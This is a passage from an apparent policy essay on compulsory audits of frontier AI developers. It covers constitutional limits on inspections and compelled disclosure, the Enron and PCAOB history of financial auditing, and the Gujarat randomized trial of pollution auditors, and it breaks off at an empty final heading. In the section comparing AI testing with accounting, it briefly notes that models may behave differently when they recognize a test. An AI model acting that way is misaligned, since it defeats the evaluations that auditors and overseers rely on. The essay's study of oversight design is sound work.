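An audit law would also be unlikely to meet the requirement that warrantless inspections be necessary, because an auditor who comes once a year by appointment does not depend on surprise. Los Angeles argued that hotels might alter their registers while they challenged an inspection in court, and the Court replied that one could say this of any record-keeping rule. The same reply would apply to a developer's logs. The requirement to limit inspectors' discretion is easier to meet. A statute that fixes the date and subject of every audit leaves officials less room for harassment than the hotel rule, which let police search any hotel as often as they liked.

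### A hearing before the penalty

The Los Angeles rule was unconstitutional because an operator who refused an inspection could be arrested on the spot. Even an operator whom police had searched ten times a day for three months without finding a violation could not safely object. The Court required the city to offer pre-compliance review and described how this could work without much trouble for the police.

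An officer first issues an administrative subpoena, which is usually a simple form and needs no evidence of a violation. Most owners will hand over the register. An owner who objects can ask a neutral decision-maker to cancel the subpoena before any search, and faces a penalty only for refusing after losing. The decision-maker can be an administrative law judge, an official who hears disputes involving government agencies, instead of a regular court. If the officer suspects that the owner will tamper with the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing or get a warrant without telling the owner. Such procedures are common. The Court cited a 2002 Justice Department count of about 335 separate federal powers to issue administrative subpoenas.

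This is the safer route for AI audits because it works whether or not courts treat AI development as closely regulated. A statute could give the developer two weeks to contest an auditor's request and require it to preserve the records in the meantime. Fines could start only after a ruling, so that the developer could object without accumulating them while it waits for a hearing.

Allowing a hearing before a developer must comply would delay audits. A determined developer could contest every request, and its model might be on sale for months before the auditor saw the file. Short deadlines and narrow grounds for objection would help. Leaving the hearing out would be worse, because *Patel* also confirmed that a business may challenge an inspection law as a whole, not just a particular use of it. A developer could therefore have the entire inspection power struck down because the law didn't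 provide for a hearing.

### Silence for people but not for companies

The law treats companies and citizens most differently on self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), Edwin Hale, an officer of a tobacco company under investigation, refused to answer a federal grand jury's questions or hand over the company's papers. The Supreme Court held that a corporation has no right to withhold documents because they incriminate it. Adopting the concession theory of the corporation, the Court reasoned that the state may investigate whether corporations have abused their powers because it creates them, whereas an individual owes the state no such account.

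The Court did hold that the Fourth Amendment protects corporations from unreasonable searches and that the grand jury's demand on Hale's company was far too sweeping. Move to Amend's *Hale v. Henkel*, a page by a group that campaigns against constitutional rights for corporations, calls the result "an ill-gotten right to privacy". Under this ruling, an AI developer may refuse an overly broad demand for documents, but not on the grounds that the documents are incriminating.

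In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury ordered Randy Braswell, the president and owner of two small companies, to produce their records. He objected that the act of producing them would incriminate him. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had to comply because he held the records as the companies' representative. Prosecutors could use the documents against him but could not tell a jury that he had produced them. If he had never incorporated his business, he could have argued that handing over the same papers would incriminate him personally. The ruling therefore depended on legal form, which makes only a modest difference to the moral case for an audit.

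Employees keep the privilege against self-incrimination for their own testimony. An engineer may refuse to tell an auditor that she falsified a safety test if a prosecutor could use her answer to convict her. Her refusal does not excuse her employer from producing the test logs, and she cannot stay silent merely to save the company from a fine.

### Findings that the developer must publish

An audit law may require a developer to publish its auditor's findings, which raises the question of compelled speech. Courts are lenient when the government requires a business to state plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require him to disclose this. It said that a state may require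 "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this rule. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court voted five to four not to apply the lenient test, because the notice did not describe the centres' own services and abortion was a controversial subject.

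In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against two state laws that required technology companies to write reports. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. The businesses had to give the reports to the state's Attorney General on request but did not have to publish them. The court still found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about harmful speech and act as censors. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state needed an exceptionally strong justification because it was making the companies take a position on disputed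 political questions.

These rulings threaten AI safety audits less than they may seem to. The judges in *NetChoice* said that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. An auditor can check whether a developer has tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons without asking the developer to take sides on hate speech. But asking whether a chatbot spreads political misinformation comes much closer to what the court rejected.

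xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, is now testing how far these cases protect AI companies. It has sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether any of it is copyrighted. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models, and found nothing in the text of the law that tried to change what a model says.

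Although Bernal refused to block California's law, he applied a stricter test than the one in *Zauderer*. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he used intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a substantial interest and is reasonably tailored to it. He also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but it needed to show that it was likely to win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, filed one of the briefs supporting the law. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that the public needs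 to know more about these systems and that the companies control the information.

An audit report, unlike a data summary, includes an outsider's verdict. The closest parallel may be a pair of California climate laws. One requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions and pay an outside firm to check the figures, and the other requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. In August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either law in *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk law during an appeal but left the emissions law in force. It did not explain why, so the difference is only weak evidence that requirements to disclose audited facts are easier to defend than requirements to give opinions about risk.

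If so, a compliance audit is legally safer than an adequacy assessment. A state could probably require a developer to disclose that it skipped two of the nine tests its safety framework promised. Requiring it to announce that its model is too dangerous to sell would be harder to defend, because that judgement is disputed and the developer may sincerely disagree with it. The state can avoid much of the problem by publishing the auditor's report itself and letting the developer attach a reply. The developer then has to supply information but does not have to endorse the conclusion.

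### Trade secrets

Monsanto, a chemical company, had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. It sued over rules that let the agency disclose some of the data and use them to judge competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the Fifth Amendment may require the government to pay for destroying them.

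The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each piece of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing them could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, the law specified how the agency could use and disclose the data, and Monsanto still submitted them in exchange for permission to sell its products. The usual remedy for a taking was money rather than an order to stop the disclosure.

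A legislature should announce before the first audit who will see a developer's secrets and what may become public. But advance notice does not guarantee that a disclosure will be lawful. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients, even though the tobacco companies knew about the law and wanted to keep selling there.

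xAI makes a takings claim as well. Goodwin (2026), a law firm, summarizes its argument that the quality and uniqueness of training data are central to a model's competitive advantage, so forced disclosure takes the company's property without payment. Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that he found xAI's claims too general and abstract to succeed as written. It didn't help xAI that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* mentions this and also identifies a better argument for xAI, which is that the law covers systems that companies released before it existed. Those developers had no chance to take the disclosure rule into account.

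Confidentiality rules for auditors would prevent most such disputes, because Monsanto objected that the agency would release its data to the public and help its competitors. A developer could object on similar grounds only if the law required its methods to be published, or if the auditor leaked them or worked for a rival.

### The European approach

European courts make similar distinctions. In 1985 French officials investigating road-building contracts raided 56 companies on the same day and took thousands of documents. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Colas Est v. France* (2002) that the right to respect for one's home can cover a company's offices. It found that the raids had violated this right because the law gave officials too much discretion and no judge had approved the searches. The court accepted that the state might have more freedom to search business premises than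 private homes.

Companies have a slightly stronger right to silence under European Union law than under American law. In *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company under investigation for price-fixing must supply facts and documents even if they help to prove its guilt, but that the European Commission may not force it to give answers that admit the offence. Individuals have a stronger right than companies. In *DB v. Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and another €50,000 for failing to cooperate with its questions. The court held that a regulator may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could expose him to a penalty of a criminal nature, but that this right does not allow him to skip the hearing or stall.

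### A developer that withholds its records

Suppose a state law gives government auditors the right to see a developer's full records of tests for dangerous biological abilities. The developer hands over copies but blacks out the test questions, a description of its safeguards, the engineers' names and a memo from its lawyer. When the auditors ask for the originals, the developer refuses, and the state seeks a fine.

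The developer's claim that the records might incriminate it would fail at once under *Hale*. Its claim that the auditors need a specific suspicion is almost as weak, since *Camara* and *Morton Salt* both allow routine checks. The developer would have a much stronger case if the law let the state fine it before anyone had heard its objections. Whether the demand is too broad depends on its wording. "All records of the biological tests for this model" is probably narrow enough, but "all communications about safety" probably isn't.

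Compelled speech is a poor reason to withhold existing documents from an auditor, because the developer does not have to write or say anything new. The objection is serious if the law makes the developer publicly admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The trade-secret objection is also weak if the auditors keep the test questions and safeguards confidential, but it is strong if the state plans to post them online, which would create a security risk as well.

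The engineers' names deserve some protection, but the auditors may need to interview those engineers, so the developer could replace the names with codes and reveal a name when asked. The developer has its strongest case for withholding the lawyer's memo. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court confirmed that companies can keep communications with their lawyers confidential, and a general right to see "full records" probably does not override that. If the developer shared the memo, people suing the company might later argue that it had given up the privilege. The privilege covers the legal advice but not the test results the memo discusses.

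Now suppose that the auditor is a private firm that the developer hires. If no law required the audit, the Constitution would hardly matter, because it mainly restrains governments. The developer would at most have broken a contract. If a statute requires the audit, the state cannot escape the Constitution just by having a private firm do the work. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, although it upheld the tests as reasonable. (Whether a state may also let a private auditor make binding decisions is a separate question about delegating public power.)

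Hiring a private auditor weakens several of the developer's objections to inspection. The developer can choose a firm that does not work for its rivals and write strict confidentiality terms into the contract. If the developer refuses an inspection, the firm can only report the refusal to the state, because it cannot arrest anyone or impose a fine. If the state must then persuade a judge before collecting a penalty, the developer gets a hearing before it is penalized, much as *Patel* requires.

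But the developer may lose control over any copies the auditor takes away. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment right to stop the government from getting his records from the bank. Prosecutors might similarly get a developer's files from the audit firm. This risk is a good reason for a developer to insist that the auditor read the unredacted records on the developer's premises, but not to refuse to show them.

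## The audit of company accounts

The financial audit is the oldest compulsory audit that private firms carry out, and the one that advocates of auditing AI developers most often copy. A company's managers draw up its accounts. An accounting firm then checks a selection of the entries against invoices, bank statements and other evidence, and gives a written opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under accounting rules. The opinion does not recommend the company as an investment. Ernst & Young gave Lehman Brothers a clean opinion in January 2008, less than eight months before the bank failed.

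### A condition of selling shares

After the stock-market crash of 1929, a US Senate committee investigated how banks had sold securities to the public. Its lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, showed that National City Bank had sold Peruvian bonds even though its own staff had warned that Peru was a bad risk. Congress responded with the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies offering shares to the public to publish a balance sheet and a profit statement certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require annual certified accounts from companies whose shares trade on an exchange.

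Congress considered having government officials audit company accounts. At a hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, the representative of New York's accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. Congress left auditing to private firms, but the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue an accountant who certified false figures, unless he can show that he investigated them reasonably.

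Few businesses now dispute this duty in principle. A company that sells shares is asking for money from people who cannot walk through its warehouse or read its bank statements. A company that dislikes audits can stay private and borrow from a bank, so the argument that public companies consent to them is unusually strong. The duty also changed less than one might expect, because many companies already had auditors. George Benston calculated in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) that 82 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange had them in 1926, because investors and lenders wanted them.

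An audit of a frontier developer would mainly protect outsiders, who cannot avoid the risk by refusing to buy shares, as a wary investor can. That gives the state a stronger reason to intervene, but it also leaves less private demand to keep the auditors honest.

### What Andersen knew about Enron

Enron was an energy-trading company in Houston, and Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, was its auditor for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had earlier also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Andersen staff had permanent offices in Enron's building, and some later took jobs with Enron, including its future chief accounting officer.

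Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with Enron. Some helped set up entities called the Raptors, which promised to cover Enron's losses on certain investments. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own shares, so the promise was worth little if the share price fell. An investigation for Enron's board, led by the law school dean William Powers, found in 2002 that the Raptors had kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's reported earnings in little more than a year.

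Andersen knew a great deal about these arrangements. According to the Powers investigation, Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on Fastow's partnerships and a related entity, Chewco. In February 2001 its senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept Enron. Carl Bass, an expert whom Andersen's audit teams consulted on difficult questions, objected to part of the Raptors accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

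Enron did deceive its auditor about some things. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had hidden an agreement showing that Chewco had too little outside money to stay off Enron's books. But more access would not have helped with the Raptors, since Andersen's own expert had seen the problem.

It is less clear how much the consulting fees mattered. Even without them, Enron paid Andersen $25 million a year, and the partner in charge of the audit had built his career on the account. Research from the time is divided. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002) that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of manipulated earnings. Mark DeFond and colleagues, in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), found no evidence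 that such fees made auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail.

In October 2001 Enron announced huge losses, and staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, began shredding Enron documents. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice the following June, and that August it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury too loose a definition of the crime, but by then the firm had almost no business left. Only four accounting firms of that size remained, and destroying another would have left many big companies struggling to find an auditor. When KPMG, one of the four, admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and deferred the criminal case. A government that relies on two or three AI audit firms would have the same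 trouble punishing one of them.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms

In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, announced that it had hidden $3.8 billion of expenses. Its internal auditors had found the fraud. Five weeks later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the big accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte approved Andersen's quality controls a month after Enron's bankruptcy. The act replaced these reviews with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them. Only two of its five members may be certified accountants. The board must inspect the firms with the most clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

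The act also bans an audit firm from selling its audit clients bookkeeping, internal auditing, the design of financial computer systems and several other services. It may sell a client tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, agrees beforehand. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change firms after ten years. Under the act, chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this rule.

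Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors, an arrangement that researchers later tested on pollution auditors in Gujarat, but it moved the power to hire and dismiss the auditor from management to the board's audit committee. That makes sense for accounts, because the audit is meant to protect shareholders and the directors represent them. It would work less well for AI safety, because shareholders profit when a developer releases a model early and bear only part of any resulting harm.

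### What the inspectors find

The board's inspectors reopen finished audits and look for cases in which the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that they reviewed parts of 780 audits in 2025 and found such deficiencies in 23 percent of them, down from 38 percent in 2024. The rates differ widely between kinds of firm:

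| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms inspected | 38% | 23% |
| US Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

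The board chooses most of the audits it inspects by risk, as Ho and Flook (2026) note in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, so these figures don't describe the average audit. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The industry's Center for Audit Quality says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. Still, after nine decades of compulsory audits and more than two decades of inspections, the inspectors found too little evidence behind almost a quarter of the opinions they examined.

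George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the board for 12 years, suggests in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the improvement at the Big Four may be partly an illusion. EY's rate fell from 28 percent to 5 percent in a year. Firms can challenge draft findings in private, and the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, though they had all carried the same date the year before. Kramer suspects that the board removed some of its inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculation. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

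Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000, but a change in which audits the inspectors chose could have lowered the rate. His comparison also starts in 2022, when the rate was unusually high. The rate was 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8 percent is less surprising. Outsiders cannot determine why the rate fell because the law keeps the drafts secret.

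### The board's legal position

Thomson Reuters' *After Jarkesy, three auditor suits test the PCAOB’s enforcement powers* explains that the board is a nonprofit corporation rather than a federal agency but counts as part of the government for constitutional purposes. The SEC must approve the board's rules and its budget, which comes mostly from a fee on public companies and brokers. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the law protected the board's members too strongly from dismissal, struck out that protection and let the board continue.

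In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to give the board's work to the SEC (Accounting Today, *House tax bill includes provision eliminating PCAOB*), but the Senate removed the provision. The board still exists, but the SEC has replaced all but one of its members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). In November 2026 the board approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC has yet to approve (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). The board's disciplinary cases fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026).

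Accountants are also challenging the board's funding, appointments and in-house trials in court. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025) reports that the Trump administration is defending the board. In one of these cases, an appeals court ruled in June 2026 only that the accountant who sued could not remain anonymous, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026). A body that supervised AI auditors could expect similar lawsuits. The officials above it could also weaken it without any change in the law, by appointing more lenient members and cutting its budget.

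### How far the comparison holds

Financial auditors have detailed rules for what a company must record and how an auditor must check it. AI auditors have no comparable rules but could get them, at least for ordinary matters such as who may copy a model's weights or who must approve a release.

AI auditing could also become a profession, though more slowly. By 1933 every US state already licensed accountants, who had thousands of clients between them. Legislatures can create exams, licences and liability for AI auditors, but they cannot increase the number of frontier developers, so AI auditors would still depend on a few clients.

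Measurement is a harder problem. Two accountants who count the same cash should get the same total, and they can ask the bank to confirm it. The results of tests for a model's dangerous abilities depend on how hard the tester tries, models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and no third party can confirm that a model is safe. The difference is smaller than the cash example suggests, because accounts also contain many estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Ho and Flook list the testing of estimates among the most common failings at the two firms with the highest deficiency rates among the six largest audit firms.

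Some facts about AI developers, such as whether a company released the same version of a model that it tested, are as easy to check as a bank balance if someone recorded them. Since 1977, federal law has required public companies to keep accurate books, whether or not an audit is planned. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that AI oversight also needs records made as events happen. A record-keeping requirement is probably the easiest part of the accounting system to copy, and an audit of a developer would be nearly useless without it.

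Of the features of company auditing, AI auditing is least likely to gain an equivalent of investors. Investors lose money on false accounts, so they have a reason to read audit reports, sell their shares and sue. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers by charging more after a bad audit, but no insurer could cover the worst disasters. The public would have to depend on the state to act on what auditors find.

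### Does the standard or the duty come first?

Many people want lawmakers to settle the standard before they require an audit. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* uses finance and accounting as models and suggests that industry and civil society create the standards. Without a standard, an auditor might read a few documents and declare a developer compliant, and customers and officials would then trust the developer more than they should.

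In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets, including goods in warehouses that did not exist. Price Waterhouse had certified the accounts every year. It had not visited the warehouses, because normal practice did not require it to.

The same scandal supports the opposite view. People who want AI audits soon can fairly say that the duty to audit companies produced the standards, since auditors learned what to check from their mistakes. In 1939 the accounting profession told auditors to watch clients count their stock and to ask clients' customers to confirm what they owed. It adopted general auditing standards only in 1948, 15 years after the Securities Act. In Britain, a 1900 law required every company to have an auditor, but the auditor did not have to be a qualified accountant until the late 1940s.

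Sarbanes-Oxley required auditors of public companies to judge the companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. Checking whether these procedures exist and work is more like checking an AI developer's safety framework than adding up figures is. The board had no standard for this when Congress acted. It issued one in 2004, and companies soon complained about the expense. A survey by Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million among companies with average revenue of $5 billion. In 2007 the board replaced the standard with a simpler one that focused on the greatest risks.

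On this record, waiting for a complete standard would be a mistake, especially as developers who dislike audits could prolong the discussion for years. But the accountants of 1933 already had licences and shared methods and could be sued, so their early certificates were worth something. AI auditors are starting with less, and a mistaken certificate could cause more than financial harm. A legislature could begin with facts that auditors can already check, and have them report what they examined, what they found and what they could not verify, instead of certifying that a developer is safe.

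## The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

Four economists and the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, tested whether auditors report differently when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays them. They changed the terms on which auditors worked at about half of 473 factories, then sent other engineers to measure the same pollution again (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

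### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the trial. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered yearly audits of the most polluting kinds of factory. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its auditor.

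The rules looked strict. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false readings. A factory that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

The low price of audits suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories under this system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time). Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, cost about 40,000. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to use and reviewed them only briefly. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow them up, and lost. The audit requirement had a clear legal basis and heavy penalties, but it gave the board almost no information it could act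 on.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers took every eligible plant they could identify around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

- The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept the choice.
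- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. They tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

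Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the ordinary system. The auditors there had no warning that anyone might check their work, and the results did not affect their pay.

### False readings just below the limit

The pattern is clearest in the readings for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 93 percent of plants met it, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, probably because such readings attract less attention than very low ones.

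| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average gap between auditors' and engineers' readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths and the average understatement by more than two-thirds. The gap under the ordinary system was 0.30 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that is about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit.

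In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit under the reformed rules than under the old ones. The result therefore did not arise because better auditors volunteered for the reformed system. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and reported it more honestly when doing so no longer lost them business.

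The reform did not make more factories file an audit. About 30 percent of the plants in each group filed nothing in the first year, although some of these had closed or disputed that they had to file. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the ordinary system, especially dirty plants were among those that did not file, and more honest auditors cannot help when a company avoids being audited.

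### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the reformed system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, says that plants cut air and water pollutants by 28 percent, which makes the result sound broader than it was.

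The estimated fall in pollution also depends on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and other samples from them were far above average. Their argument is persuasive, but the evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more truthful.

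The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly at the worst polluters, probably because the board was much more likely to punish them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent.

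### Which part of the reform mattered

Every plant in the reformed group got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and the chance of re-measurement, so comparing the two groups shows only the combined effect of the three changes. Testing each change separately would have required several smaller groups, and 473 plants were too few for that.

The parts also depend on one another. If auditors receive a fixed fee but factories still choose them, a factory can look for a lenient auditor. If a regulator assigns auditors at random but nobody checks their readings, an auditor can skip the measurements, keep the fee and perhaps take a bribe. With checks alone, auditors who want to be rehired would still have a reason to please the factory.

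The accuracy bonus began a year later than the other reforms, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the reformed system relative to plants in the ordinary one. But every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time, so this was not a randomized test of the bonus, and another change that year could have caused the increase.

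This uncertainty matters because governments have adopted the reform in parts, and the trial supports these partial versions less strongly than the full package. Gujarat's board approved the reform in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court's permission. Software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed fee, but as of 2019 the board had not introduced on-site re-measurement. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that assign environmental auditors at random and leave fees to later guidelines.

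### Clothing suppliers, town halls and Korean companies

Big brands often send private inspectors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Inspectors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the same supplier before. Teams with more training in audit skills reported more violations.

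These effects are far smaller than the one in Gujarat. The comparison is loose because Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no second measurement to show how many the inspectors missed. They also did not randomize who paid, although they compared audits of the same supplier over time and controlled for many other differences. Still, their results suggest that changing only who pays may have only a small effect.

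An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Mayors used to pick the accountants who supervised their towns' budgets. From 2012, as each auditor's term ended, the state replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that had already switched with towns still waiting. Random assignment raised towns' net budget surpluses by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly because the towns collected more property tax.

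The Italian case resembles AI auditing in that a second visitor can't easily verify the auditors' work with an instrument, because they serve for three years and advise on the budget as well as checking it. The results suggest that independence helps even when work is hard to verify. But the draw also ended reappointment and brought in thousands of new auditors, so it too changed several things at once. A later summary of the study reports larger effects where the auditors had more expertise, so drawing from a pool of independent people who don't understand what they are auditing may work less well. In 2019 the large cities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

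Since 2019, South Korea has tried a compromise for company accounts in which a company chooses its own auditor for six years and the regulator then appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found that this system was associated with better financial reporting. But Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that auditors the regulator appointed because a company had breached financial criteria did no better work, and that some improvement came in the year before an appointment. Companies argue that the prospect of a new auditor was enough to cause this improvement, regardless of who chose the auditor.

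Korea also shows why Gujarat's fixed fee was sensible, since a client that cannot refuse its auditor needs some protection on price. Average audit fees for listed Korean companies rose 82 percent between 2017 and 2020, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*. New minimum audit hours account for part of the rise, but companies complained most about audits where they could not choose the firm.

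### Applying the results to AI developers

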